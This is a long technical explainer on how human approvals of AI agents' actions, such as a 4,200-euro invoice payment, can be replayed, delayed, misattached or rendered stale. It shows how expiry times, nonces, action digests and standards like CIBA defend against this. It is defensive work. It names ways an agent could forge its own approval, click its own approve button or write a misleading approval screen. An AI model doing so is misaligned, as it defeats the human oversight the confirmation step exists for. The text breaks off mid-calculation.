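# Replay and asynchronous-approval attacks on human confirmation of automated actions, and time-limited approvals as a defence

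## How a confirmation step works and where an approval can be misused

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, today usually with a language model choosing the next action. Many agents can pay bills, delete files, publish pages or send messages. The people who deploy them often add a confirmation step, which stops the agent before such an action until a person approves or refuses it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) looked at 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 used approval at run time. They note that a single task in a coding agent can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

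Between a person's click and the action, the approval exists only as data, called an approval token. Anyone who holds the token can copy it, delay it or attach it to something else. In a replay, an attacker presents an approval again after it has been used, or in a setting for which nobody gave it. In an asynchronous-approval attack, the attacker gets approval from a person who did not start the request, or holds back a real approval and uses it later. The name comes from asynchronous approval, in which a person answers at a different time or on a different device from the request. This is normal for agents that work while their owners do something else. The usual defences are an expiry time, a single-use number, and a cryptographic link between the approval and one exact action.

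### One payment, from request to execution

An agent that handles a company's invoices finds a bill for 4,200 euros from a supplier and prepares the payment. Dana, who keeps the accounts, has to confirm it. An approval service stores the agent's proposal, shows it to Dana and records her answer. The executor, here the component that holds the bank credentials, makes the payment but can still refuse to. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this component the sink.

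| Moment | Time |
|---|---|
| The agent creates the request | 09:00:00 |
| The approval service shows it to Dana | 09:00:02 |
| Dana approves | 09:06:30 |
| The executor pays | 09:06:31 |

The decision window is the time the system allows for Dana to answer the request. She took 6 minutes and 28 seconds. The use window is the time the system allows between her answer and the execution, and the executor needed one second. A designer can limit one window and forget the other. Some products set a single limit for both windows together. According to its documentation, Ping Identity, which sells login software, gives a transaction token a default life of 180 seconds, after which the system deletes the token and the user has to start over. Under that default, Dana's request would have expired at 09:03:00, three and a half minutes before she pressed the button.

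Banks worked out most of this sequence before agents existed. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a web-security foundation, divides an authorisation into six steps. The user (1) enters the transaction data and (2) requests authorisation. The application (3) starts its authorisation mechanism. The user (4) checks the data and responds with a credential, and the application (5) validates the response and (6) executes the transaction. In Dana's case, the agent has taken over the first two steps. She didn't type the supplier's account number, so most of what she knows about this payment comes from the screen she saw at 09:00:02.

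### What the approval record holds

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. Change one bit of the input and, as NIST's *message digest* entry in the glossary of the US standards institute puts it, a completely different digest results. The hash of the complete payment order (payee, account, amount, currency, invoice number) is its action digest, and an order for 4,201 euros has another one. A stray space also changes the digest, so both sides must first write the order in the same way. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compute

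h = SHA-256(canonical form of the action)

where the canonical form fixes how the software writes the fields down. They leave the agent's own explanation of the action out of the hashed data.

A nonce is a value used only once that lets a verifier tell a new message from an old one. According to NIST's *nonce* entry, a nonce can be a random value, a timestamp or a sequence number, and need not be unpredictable. A plain counter is therefore enough to reveal a second use, but it makes a poor challenge because an outsider could guess the next value and prepare for it.

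The holder of a private key uses it to sign data digitally, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows which key signed the data and that the data have not changed since. NIST's *digital signature* entry lists origin authentication, data integrity and non-repudiation (the signer cannot credibly deny having signed).

A minimal record of Dana's approval looks like this:

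```
action_digest   SHA-256 of the complete payment order
approver        Dana
issued_at       09:06:30
expires_at      09:21:30
nonce           16 random bytes
```

The fields and the 15-minute life come from a set of lecture slides, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*. Before it pays, the executor makes three checks:

1. The current time is earlier than `expires_at`.
2. The digest of the payment it is about to make equals `action_digest`.
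3. The nonce is not on its list of used nonces. The executor adds it to the list in the same step.

If the executor checks the list and writes to it in separate steps, two copies of the token that arrive together can both pass the check. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require the system to consume an approval atomically, as one indivisible operation.

The slides' record has no signature, which is acceptable if the executor reads it directly from the approval service. If the record travels through the agent as an approval token, the approval service or Dana's own device has to sign it, because otherwise the agent could write one itself. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a product manager's opinion piece in Biometric Update, points out that a record also means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button.

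The 15 minutes start when Dana answers, so they limit how long her approval can be used but not how long she can take to give it. The request could sit on her phone until Friday, and her tap would still produce an approval record valid for the full 15 minutes.

### What the three checks catch

The table changes the example in one respect at a time and gives the result of each check, with the record as above.

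| Change to the example | Expiry | Digest | Nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone presents the token again at 09:10 | passes | passes | **fails** |
| The approval service issues a second token for the same answer | passes | passes | passes |
| Someone presents the token with another payee | passes | **fails** | passes |
| The supplier has withdrawn the invoice | passes | passes | passes |
| Someone holds the token back on its way to the executor | **fails** from 09:21:30 | passes | passes |
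| Someone holds Dana's answer back on its way to the approval service | passes | passes | passes |
| A stranger began the request | passes | passes | passes |

When the token comes back at 09:10, it has not expired and the payment is unchanged, so only the nonce can prevent a second payment of 4,200 euros to the supplier. One of the definitions that NIST collects has a nonce used only once "within a specified context". Two executors with separate lists of used nonces are two contexts, so each would accept the token once. Kodathala and colleagues accordingly count an approval as replayable if one response causes two executions, or an execution in another session. A shared list closes this gap, and so does an approval record that names the one executor allowed to use it.

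A lost message causes a worse version of the same failure, with no attacker involved. The executor pays, but its acknowledgement never reaches the agent, and the agent asks again. If the approval service issues a new token for the same approval, that token has a new nonce, so all three checks pass and the supplier receives 8,400 euros. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the case with a 500-dollar transfer and calls it semantic replay. The fix is to keep a lasting record of Dana's answer, however many tokens are issued for it, and to send the same identifier, called an idempotency key, with every retry so that the bank applies the payment only once. In a harmless parallel from the Biometric Update piece, an employee called Emily requests access to a dashboard. The request goes through but the response times out, and an identical retry returns the original tracking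 number without creating a second request.

The digest works well against the misuse of an approval to pay someone else. European payment law has a narrower form of the same rule. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) requires that an authentication code be specific to the amount and the payee, and that any change to either make the code invalid. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, ties its payment mandate to one particular checkout through a hash of the checkout data. For the digest to work, the executor must hash the order it is about to send to the bank, because a copy that arrived with the token may not match that order. The digest must also cover every detail that matters. A code tied only to the amount and payee would stay valid if someone changed the account the money comes from.

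Suppose the supplier withdraws the invoice at 09:10 and the executor, working through a queue, reaches Dana's payment at 09:12. The payment order is unchanged, so the digest matches. The nonce is new, and the token has nine minutes left. But the approval is stale, meaning that its supporting facts changed, or the approver withdrew it, before the action ran. UT Austin's slides deal with this by listing the preconditions next to the action and testing them again at execution. For Dana, the precondition would be that the invoice is still open. If a precondition has failed, the system stops and prepares a new request rather than adapting the old approval.

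Dana may also withdraw her approval before the payment is made. Santos-Grueiro describes a deployment in which the owner revokes the only approval while the software, its target and its specification stay unchanged. A check of the resource alone passes, so the deployment goes ahead without authority. The executor therefore has to check the invoice in the accounting system and the approval in the approval service, in a single operation with the payment. Otherwise, either could change between the check and the payment.

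A one-minute use window would also have blocked the 09:12 payment, but only by accident. An expiry time limits how long the facts can change before the executor acts, but it doesn't show whether they have changed. They can also change before the use window opens. The agent read the invoice before 09:00:00, so a withdrawal at 09:04 would have gone undetected even in the original timeline, where the executor acted one second after Dana.

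An attacker can also hold an answer back and deliver it later. A teaching page of the U.S. Naval Academy defines a replay attack as a valid transmission "maliciously or fraudulently repeated or delayed", which would include this case. A single-use check doesn't stop a delayed message, because that message is the only one sent. The defence that works depends on where the delay occurs. If someone holds the finished token between the approval service and the executor, the token expires at 09:21:30, and the damage is at most a payment 15 minutes late. If someone holds Dana's tap before it reaches the approval service and delivers it at 14:00, the service writes an otherwise correct record with `issued_at` 14:00:00 and `expires_at` 14:15:00, even though Dana approved in the morning.

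The missing property here is a limit on the decision window, enforced through challenge binding. The approval service creates a nonce and a deadline together with the request at 09:00:00, and accepts Dana's answer only if it contains that nonce and arrives by the deadline. OWASP recommends limiting the time between generating the challenge and completing the authorisation, because attackers often pass captured credentials along and use them by hand, which takes time. Alternatively, Dana's phone could sign the time of her tap. The approval service would then depend on the phone's clock, and clock skew, the difference between the clocks of two machines, would use up part of the limit. Neither design detects a delay that stays inside the window.

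### A genuine approval of the wrong request

Suppose someone else started the payment, and the approval service sent it to Dana's phone as usual. When she approves it, the digest matches the payment, the nonce is new, the time is valid, and the signature, if there is one, is hers. The record identifies the approver but not whoever started the request, so the executor cannot compare the two.

Designers of login systems know this problem from flows that start on one device and end on another, such as a television that shows a code for the user's phone. Duende Software's *Best Current Practices for Cross-Device Flows* (2022), a vendor's blog post, quotes an early draft of an internet standard, which says that the channel between the two devices is unauthenticated and the user must judge whether to trust the request. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the finished document in August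 2026 as Kasselman, Fett and Skokan's *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*. For Dana, the fix is to verify the link between the two ends. The approval service would accept requests only from an agent session that belongs to her, write the requester into the record, and show her who began the request and when. An agent that works unattended weakens one of her defences, because an unexpected prompt is no longer a reason for suspicion.

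OWASP also warns that when logging in and authorising a payment require the same action, a user can answer a challenge for someone else's transaction, thinking she is only signing in. It recommends using different actions for the two and telling the user clearly what she is signing.

That message matters because the record has a digest that ties it to the payment but nothing that ties it to the words on Dana's screen. If the agent writes those words, she may approve a description that leaves something out. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey, a signing key kept on the user's device, signs a challenge without displaying it, so the user sees only what the page shows. They propose having trusted code generate the display from the same data it hashes.

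Even with an honest display, none of the checks can establish that Dana understood what she approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that the holder of a key produced a signature, which current systems do reliably, from proving that a person understood and intended the specific effect. It calls the second an open problem that more cryptography will not solve. Dana may have spent her 6 minutes and 28 seconds comparing the account number with the invoice, or talking to somebody else on the phone. The record is the same in both cases, and only studies of people can show how often approvers do each.

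## What protocol analysis proves about nonces, timestamps and expiry

In protocol analysis, researchers assume the encryption is unbreakable and study what an attacker can still do by copying, delaying and redirecting messages. The results are arguments about designs, so they hold for every system that meets the assumptions. Researchers worked out most of the results relevant to late and repeated approvals between 1978 and 1994, while studying how computers could verify who they were communicating with.

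### The third message of Needham and Schroeder

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) described how two computers that share no secret can agree on one. Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder on every communication path who could alter, copy, replay or invent messages. Each computer shares a long-term key with a trusted server, S, and nobody else. Below, { x }K means x encrypted with the key K.

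```
1   A → S   A, B, N1
2   S → A   { N1, B, CK, { CK, A }KB }KA
3   A → B   { CK, A }KB
4   B → A   { N2 }CK
5   A → B   { N2 − 1 }CK
```

A asks the server for a key to use with B and includes a nonce, N1. The server generates a new conversation key, CK, and returns it in message 2 with an encrypted package that only B can decrypt. A checks that the reply contains N1, because otherwise an intruder could replay an earlier message 2 and make A reuse an old key. A also checks for B's name, because an intruder could have altered the request to connect A to somebody else. In message 3, A forwards the package to B.

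A knows that CK is new because it arrived with a nonce A had just chosen. B can't tell this from his package, because he contributed nothing to it and nothing in it shows when the server made it. Needham and Schroeder noticed this difference. B could check CK against every key A had used before, but he would have to remember those keys indefinitely, so they used messages 4 and 5 instead, in which B sends a nonce encrypted with CK and A returns it less one.

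That exchange shows that the other party currently knows CK, but it shows that the package is recent only if no old conversation key has leaked. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Maria Sacco dropped that assumption in *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (1981). An intruder with an old key and a copy of the matching message 3 can get B to accept both, and can then answer B's nonce because the answer requires only the old key. *Authentication Revisited* later restated the criticism that, under the 1978 protocol, the intruder could go on posing as A indefinitely.

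What B lacked was evidence of the package's age. In the repaired protocol, which the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* entry lists message by message, the server adds the time, T:

```
1   A → S   A, B
2   S → A   { B, CK, T, { CK, A, T }KB }KA
3   A → B   { CK, A, T }KB
```

B refuses the package if T is too far from his own clock. He no longer needs messages 4 and 5, so the protocol shrinks from five messages to three. However, a thief can still use a leaked key until its timestamp is too old for B to accept.

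Dana's approval token is much like the package in message 3, because a trusted service makes it and the agent carries it to an executor that had no part in making it. Suppose the executor sends the agent a new nonce before paying, and the agent returns it correctly. The executor then knows that the agent is running, but not when Dana pressed the button. A nonce is evidence only about the age of the message that contains it, and only for the party that chose it. For the executor to know that Dana's answer is recent, her phone must include the executor's nonce in what it signs.

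### Two ways to show that a message is new

With a nonce, the verifier chooses an unpredictable value N at time t0 and receives an answer containing N at time t1. Nobody could have known N before t0, so somebody produced the answer between t0 and t1. The verifier reads both times from its own clock, so clock skew does not affect the result. The method requires a round trip and enough memory to keep each open challenge until an answer arrives or the deadline passes.

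A timestamp lets a sender show that a message is fresh using only that message, without first receiving anything from the verifier. However, the two clocks must agree to within a known bound. The verifier must also record recent messages, since a copy that arrives within the time tolerance looks exactly like the original. A message from a sender with a slow clock looks like a replay, so a verifier that accepts older timestamps to accommodate slow clocks also gives attackers more time to replay a message.

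Either method could have repaired the 1978 protocol. In the repair by Schroeder and colleagues, B first supplies a nonce, which the server then puts into the package. *A key distribution protocol using event markers* describes another repair that doesn't require participants to keep track of absolute time.

Asking Dana for approval already takes a round trip, so including a nonce in the request adds no extra message and removes any dependence on her phone's clock. When the approval service then contacts the executor, there may have been no earlier exchange in which the executor could supply a nonce. Needham and Schroeder met this problem with electronic mail, where the sender may have gone by the time the message arrives. They had avoided timestamps elsewhere because timestamps require a reliable source of time across the network, but for mail they saw little alternative.

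In their solution, the recipient keeps a register of each item's source and timestamp, refuses any item that is already registered or older than a limit T, and deletes entries older than T. T has to cover both the difference between clocks and the time an item may spend in transit. This 1978 scheme already combined an expiry time with a list of used messages, the same combination that protects Dana's token.

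Cryptography cannot replace the list. Checking a signature is a calculation on the message, and the same message gives the same result each time, so the verifier can reject a repeat only if something on its side has changed since the first check. The prototype in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) uses a much stronger tool, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a request satisfies a policy without revealing the private data behind it. An attacker cannot reuse the proof for a different plan, provided the hash function resists collisions and the software always encodes a plan the same way. The proof does not prevent a second use for the same plan, so a gateway outside it has to keep a record that it can update.

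### How long the record of used approvals has to be

Suppose a verifier accepts a message with timestamp t whenever its own clock, c, satisfies

t − W ≤ c ≤ t + W

The message becomes acceptable at c = t − W, which is when it would arrive instantly from a sender whose clock is fast by W. It stops being acceptable after c = t + W. Its acceptable life is therefore 2W, and a verifier that accepted it at the first possible moment must remember it for that whole time. With r approvals a second, the record needs room for

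r × 2W = 200 × 600 = 120,000 entries

if r is 200 and W is 300 seconds. Five minutes is the customary tolerance in Kerberos, a network login system from MIT that combines the Needham-Schroeder design with timestamps. Its name for the record is a replay cache. At 40 bytes an entry, 120,000 entries take up 4.8 megabytes, which is nothing for a modern server.

Most clocks are nearly right, so most messages arrive when c is close to t and need an entry for only about W. A busy verifier that deletes each entry as soon as its message stops being acceptable would hold closer to 60,000 entries. Deleting every entry W after its message arrived would give the same saving but is unsafe, because a message from a fast clock can arrive at t − W, lose its entry at t, and be accepted again at any moment until t + W.

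The relevant limit for Dana's token is `expires_at`. The executor has to store each nonce until the token expires on the executor's own clock. At 200 approvals a second and a 15-minute lifetime, that is 180,000 entries. Without an expiry time, the executor could never delete a nonce, and the list would grow by 6.3 billion entries a year. B has the same problem in message 3. Expiry makes it practical to keep a complete record of used approvals, in addition to any protection it gives against stale ones.

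Keeping the record intact is a bigger problem than its size. If an executor that relies on timestamps restarts and loses its record, it can't tell which recent messages it has already accepted. To be safe, it must refuse every timestamp up to the restart time plus W. With W at five minutes, this shuts out senders with accurate clocks for five minutes, and those whose clocks are as far behind as the executor tolerates for ten. Writing the record to disk before acting avoids the outage. If an administrator sets the executor's fast clock back, messages whose entries it has already deleted become acceptable again. Using a clock that only moves forwards for these checks prevents this.

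Random nonces could in principle coincide. For n random values of b bits each, the chance that any two are equal is roughly

n² / 2^(b+1)

as long as the result is small. A billion 128-bit nonces give about 1.5 in 10²¹, and at 200 approvals a second it takes 58 days to issue that many. With 64 bits the chance is already about 2.7 percent. With 32 bits it reaches one half after some 77,000 nonces, or six and a half minutes.

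If a new nonce happened to match one on the list of used nonces, the executor would refuse a genuine approval, which would delay the supplier's payment but not duplicate it. A repeated challenge is more serious because an old answer would then fit a new request, although the action digest would still have to match. These figures assume a sound random number generator. A virtual machine restored from a saved state can produce the same "random" values again, and then the formula no longer applies.

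### A fast clock and an approval held back

In 1992 Li Gong described a failure of timestamps that no record of used messages can catch. If the sender's clock is fast by F, a message sent at true time s carries the timestamp s + F. An attacker who notices that the clock is fast can intercept the message before it arrives and deliver it later, without tampering with any clock. A receiver with a correct clock and an acceptance window of W will accept the message until s + F + W, when it is F + W old. The receiver has no record of the message because it has never seen it before. Correcting the sender's clock afterwards doesn't help, because the postdated message has already been sent.

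If Dana's phone signs the time of her tap, a fast phone clock can let someone use her approval hours later. Suppose the approval service accepts times within 60 seconds of its own, and the phone is two hours fast. Dana taps at 09:06:30, and the phone signs 11:06:30. If the answer arrives promptly, the service refuses it because the signed time is in the future. If someone holds it back and delivers it between 11:05:30 and 11:07:30, the service accepts it as new. By then, Dana may well have concluded that her approval had failed, because she saw no payment go through after she tapped.

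Some protocols check only that a timestamp is not too old. Under the security rules of SNMPv2, a protocol for managing network equipment, a receiver rejects a message once the local clock reaches the message's timestamp plus a permitted lifetime. According to the text of the rules reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, the delay an attacker can add is limited to a period proportional to the skew between the clocks. This is correct, but it helps only an operator who knows the skew, because a clock that is wrong by two hours allows a delay of two hours.

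Challenge binding removes the reliance on the phone's clock, but the executor still relies on the approval service's clock when it reads `expires_at`. If that clock were two hours fast, Dana's token would work until 11:21:30. The executor can refuse any token whose `issued_at` is in the future. This check would reveal the fault as soon as an ordinary token arrived, but it would not stop a token that somebody had held back for two hours. Two servers in one company can usually keep their clocks much closer together than a server and a phone can. When they do, a token can be used no later than the end of its use window plus a small skew.

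### Sorting the failures in Dana's example

Syverson's *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (1994) defines a replay as any capture of a message, or part of one, for later use, whether or not the original arrived. An approval held back and delivered later is therefore a replay, even though it arrives only once. Syverson classifies replays by where the message came from and where it ends up.

The origin is relative to a run, meaning one execution of the protocol. A *classic replay* uses a message from another run, which may have finished long ago. An *interleaving* needs two runs that overlap in time. A *run-internal* attack reuses a message within its own run. As for the destination, a *straight replay* reaches the intended recipient late, and a *deflection* goes to someone else, possibly back to the sender. If one run is one payment request, from the agent's proposal to the payment, Dana's cases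 fall out like this:

| Failure | Origin of the message | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presents the token again at 09:10 | A finished run | Intended executor |
| Someone presents the token to a second executor | A finished run, or one still open | Third party |
| Someone attaches the approval to another payment | Another run, perhaps still open | Intended executor |
| Someone holds back the token or Dana's answer | The same run | Intended recipient, late |
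| The service issues a second token for one answer | No captured message | – |
| The supplier has withdrawn the invoice | No captured message | – |
| A stranger began the request | No captured message | – |

Syverson observes that a mechanism which establishes only freshness helps only against classic replays. If the agent has two payment requests waiting for Dana at 09:05, someone could attach her answer for one to the other. The action digest will reveal the swap, but a timestamp won't, because both requests are a few minutes old.

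He adds that tying a message to its run helps only against messages from other runs. Dana's held-back answer belongs to the run in which it arrives, so its nonce is still correct at 14:00 and only the deadline stops it. Naming the recipient inside the token blocks a second executor but does not prevent straight replays.

Syverson also describes an attack on a published protocol that worked despite fresh nonces, because a recipient could mistake a nonce for a key and a three-field message for a two-field one. The protocol did not give each field an unambiguous meaning. For approvals, the canonical form of the action has to do this, and a signature that logs Dana in needs a different label from one that pays a supplier.

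Syverson's taxonomy does not cover the three rows without a captured message, so a protocol could resist every replay it lists and still pay a stranger's invoice or one that has been withdrawn.

Syverson's categories also apply to methods of proof. BAN logic, an influential set of rules from 1989 for working out what each participant is entitled to believe, addresses only classic replays. Syverson wrote in 1994 that only one tool, the US Naval Research Laboratory's protocol analyzer, appeared generally able to detect every kind of replay.

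The 1978 paper also contained a public-key protocol, and analysis with BAN logic had missed its main flaw. In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that if A began a conversation with a dishonest party, that party could use A's replies to pass as A in a conversation with B. The attack worked even though every nonce was new, because B's reply didn't contain B's name. Adding the name fixed the flaw. Of Dana's cases, this is closest to the stranger's request, in which the right person gives a genuine answer but is mistaken about whose conversation it belongs to.

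### Machine-checked and pen-and-paper proofs for approvals

Needham and Schroeder had warned that protocols like theirs were "prone to extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation", and asked for techniques to verify them. Such techniques now exist for protocols much closer to Dana's. FAPI 2.0 is a family of specifications for high-security uses of OAuth, the standard for giving an application limited access to someone's account. One member, FAPI-CIBA, covers approvals that a service requests and the user gives on a separate device.

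The OpenID Foundation (2025) states in the FAPI 2.0 Security Profile that formal analysis has proved that the profile meets its stated attacker model. A University of Stuttgart team did the work in two rounds. Its analysis of the Security Profile came out in December 2022. A year later, the foundation announced the second round in *Formal Security Analysis of FAPI 2.0 Message Signing, DCR, DCM and FAPI-CIBA* (2023). That round, funded by the Australian Government and the foundation, extended the analysis to FAPI-CIBA and several other parts.

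A result of this kind covers every possible run of a mathematical model of the protocol, which testing cannot do. The model allows any number of sessions to overlap in any order and gives the attacker specified powers. It assumes that the attacker cannot break encryption or guess a secret, and that honest participants follow the specification. The security goals are authorisation and authentication, which mean roughly that nobody else can get into the user's account or log in under the user's name.

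The Security Profile excludes public clients, which are applications that cannot keep a secret of their own, because the working group knew of no way to secure them to the same degree. An agent that runs on its owner's laptop without a protected key would be a public client. The final text of the profile dates from February 2025, more than two years after the first analysis, so the claim of proof holds for that text only if the analysed behaviour did not change in between or someone analysed the changes.

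Later work moves to agents directly. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) models four such protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exists in the model. The models contain 529 lemmas, or statements for the program to settle:

| Type of lemma | Number |
|---|---|
| The protocol can run, or a particular event can happen | 269 |
| A security property that the program refutes with a counterexample | 101 |
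| A property that the program proves for all runs | 159 |

The 269 guard against empty proofs. For example, "no payment happens without an approval" is true of any model in which a mistake makes all payments impossible. The 101 refutations are intended. Each is a machine-checked example of the protocol, as modelled, allowing something it should not. For each of the 86 cases, the program also proved a corresponding property in a reference version. One case can account for several refuted lemmas, so the 101 refutations are not 101 separate vulnerabilities.

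The whole set runs in under 100 seconds on a desktop computer, so a standards group could repeat it after every change to a draft. The program can't check whether the model accurately represents the specification. A counterexample in the baseline might be a flaw in the protocol, or it might come from a rule that the specification leaves to implementers and most of them get right.

### The person, the screen and the code

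In a protocol model, Dana's approval is an event. The program can prove that every payment follows such an event, with the same amount and payee and a nonce nobody has used before, but it cannot prove anything about the 6 minutes and 28 seconds before the approval. A modeller who wants to include Dana has to replace her with a rule, for instance that an honest user approves only requests she began. That rule excludes the stranger's request from the model by assumption. Under the opposite rule, that she approves everything, almost no confirmation step would be worth having. Experiments are needed to find out how people behave between those extremes.

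A less obvious omission is the screen. Models compare the digest in the approval with the digest of the payment, but they usually don't include the words Dana reads as a protocol message. A modeller can add the display as a message, but must then assume that whatever draws it is honest. That assumption is in doubt if the agent draws it.

A proof that a nonce can be used only once may not hold for the program that implements the protocol. A Tamarin model consists of rules, and each rule takes effect in one indivisible step. A single rule can check that the nonce is unused and record it, so the proof succeeds. A programmer may implement that rule as a database query followed by an update, which lets simultaneous copies through again. The Security Profile encourages implementers to build on existing software instead of starting from scratch.

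The link between approval and execution is also a weak point. The zero-knowledge prototype ties its proof to a plan but leaves the connection between that plan and what finally runs out of scope. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's steps, and could measure this connection in eight. In four of those eight, the code that resumes a paused agent, a hook (custom code that runs at a set point) or a stored history could still change the action after approval. In such a runtime, a correct digest comparison at the moment of approval does not stop a changed action from running unless the executor repeats the comparison just before acting.

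## What standards and draft standards require of an approval

Two companies can build compatible approval software only if someone has written down the protocol. In internet standards, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers need a good reason to ignore, and MAY marks an option. Several of the protections that would help Dana are only a SHOULD or a MAY, so a product can comply fully with a standard and still lack them. A specification is evidence of how systems are meant to behave, but not of how many behave that way.

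### A backchannel request, message by message

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is the finished standard closest to Dana's situation, in which a program asks and a person answers on her phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an addition to OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The program that asks is called the client. The provider is the service that can identify the person and reach her phone, much like the approval service in Dana's company.

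```
1   client → provider    login_hint, scope, binding_message, requested_expiry
2   provider → client    auth_req_id, expires_in, interval
3   provider ↔ phone     the person logs in and approves or refuses
4   provider → client    the tokens, by poll, ping or push
```

Message 1 goes from server to server without passing through the person's browser, which is why the flow is called backchannel. The client must authenticate itself and include exactly one hint about whom to ask. The hint can be a `login_hint` (such as an email address or phone number), a login token that the provider issued earlier, or a separate token that identifies the person. The `scope` names the access the client wants. The other two fields in the diagram, a short text for the person and the number of seconds the client would like the request to remain valid, are optional.

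A client can also sign the request, in which case it must include the intended recipient, the creation time, the earliest and latest times at which the request is valid, and a unique identifier. The request in the specification's example is valid from ten minutes before its creation time to ten minutes after, a 20-minute window that tolerates clock skew in both directions. The specification requires the identifier but does not tell the provider to store it. A provider that wants to recognise a second copy must therefore choose to keep a list of identifiers it has already received, although whoever sends the copy must still authenticate as the client.

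The provider replies at once with `auth_req_id`, a reference number for the request. It must contain at least 128 bits of randomness so that nobody can guess it. The reply must also include `expires_in`, the number of seconds the reference number is valid, counted from when the provider received the request. The provider then contacts the phone, authenticates the person and obtains a decision.

The client chooses one of three ways to learn the result when it registers with the provider:

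- **Poll:** The client keeps presenting `auth_req_id` to the provider, by default no more than once every five seconds, and hears that the request is pending until the person has answered.
- **Ping:** The provider notifies an address that the client registered, and the client then collects the tokens.
- **Push:** The provider sends the tokens themselves to that address.

With poll and ping, the client authenticates a second time before it receives anything, and the provider must check that it issued this `auth_req_id` to this client. Push has no such step, so the provider puts the `auth_req_id` and a hash of the access token into a signed login token, and the client must verify both. Fernandez and colleagues also advise anyone who uses push to consider tokens that only the holder of a particular key can use, in case somebody intercepts them.

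### Two expiry times after one tap

The request and the access token each have a field called `expires_in`, and both are 120 seconds in the specification's examples. Dana must answer and the client must collect the result before the request expires. The access token's 120 seconds start when the provider issues the token, which may be some time after Dana answered.

Let R be the life of the request, A the life of the access token, and d the number of seconds Dana takes to approve. A client that polls can put off collecting the token until the request is about to expire. The longest possible delay between her approval and the last use of the token is then

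R + A − d = 120 + 120 − 10 = 230 seconds

if she approves after ten seconds. A designer who reads "120" in both fields and concludes that her approval lasts two minutes is wrong by almost a factor of two. Push removes most of the extra time, because the client no longer decides when to collect.

An `auth_req_id` stops working once the client has exchanged it for tokens, but no similar rule limits the access token to one use. In the example it is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it as often as the executor accepts it until it expires. The response in the example also contains a refresh token, which lets a client obtain new access tokens without asking the person again. If Dana's provider issued one for a payment, the client could still be obtaining valid access tokens next month on the basis of her single tap. An approval service for single payments should therefore withhold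 refresh tokens, and the executor should treat the access token as used after one payment.

The provider decides how far to follow the client's `requested_expiry`. In Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs*, a request lasts 120 seconds by default and 300 seconds at most, both shorter than the 388 seconds Dana took.

### What the text on the phone binds

The `binding_message` is a short text, `W4SCT` in the specification's example, that the client shows on the device where the person is using the service and the provider shows on her phone. If the two texts match, she has reason to believe that the request on the phone is the one she just started.

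The user has to make the comparison herself, and the provider accepts her approval whether or not she does. The access token carries the authority that the client requested in `scope`, even if the message described something smaller. The message text therefore doesn't serve as an action digest.

The field is optional, and implementers use it for different purposes. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, makes it mandatory and uses it for a readable statement of why the client is asking. Ping Identity allows at most eight characters, chosen from letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore. That is enough for a code that links two screens but too short to describe a payment, since `4200EUR` leaves no room for the supplier's name.

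Dana's agent runs on a server, so she has no second screen showing a code to match with the one on her phone. A statement of purpose would be more useful to her, but it comes from the client, which in her case may be the agent. A designer can bind an approval to the payment itself by using Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension in which the client sends structured data, such as an amount and a creditor's account, instead of a general scope. CIBA permits profiles to add such parameters, and the executor can then compare them with the order it is about to send.

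NIST SP 800-63B-4, published in 2025, is the fourth revision of the US guideline on authentication for logins to government services. It no longer accepts a method in which the user compares a secret on two devices and taps to approve, because people may approve without comparing. Instead, the user has to transfer the secret from one device to the other, for example by typing it. The verifier may accept each secret only once and must treat the attempt as invalid if it takes longer than ten minutes. These rules cover logins and place no limit on payment approvals, but the objection to tapping without comparing applies equally to a `binding_message`.

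CIBA also offers a defence against requests that the person did not start. A client can be required to supply a `user_code`, a secret separate from the person's password, before the provider will send anything to their phone, so knowing their email address is no longer enough to trigger a request. The client must ask for the code each time and must not store it. An unattended agent, such as one that prepares payments at night, has nobody to ask, so it can't use this protection within the rules. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that providers should typically exempt clients from this requirement if they have already established a secure session with the person. An agent session already linked to Dana's account would qualify.

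### A code that the person types

Televisions and printers need a different arrangement, because they are awkward to type on and may not know who is using them. Denniss, Bradley and colleagues (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant*, let such a device ask for access without naming anyone:

```
1   device → server    client identifier, scope
2   server → device    device_code, user_code, web address, expires_in
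3   person → server    logs in at the address, types user_code, decides
4   device → server    device_code, repeatedly, until there is an answer
```

The `device_code` is a long secret that the person never sees. The `user_code` is short enough to type, such as `WDJB-MJHT`, and the server makes a new one for each request. Anybody who logs in and types it becomes the approver. (CIBA also has a `user_code`, but that one is an unrelated secret.)

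CIBA addresses each request to one person, so the provider can at least check whether the client is allowed to request that person's approval. With the device grant, the server cannot identify the approver until she enters the code, and her knowledge of the code is all that links her to the device. The server cannot distinguish a code she read off her own television from one a stranger sent her, and device-code phishing depends on this.

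The short code also has to resist guessing. Eight characters from an alphabet of 20 consonants give

20⁸ = 25.6 billion

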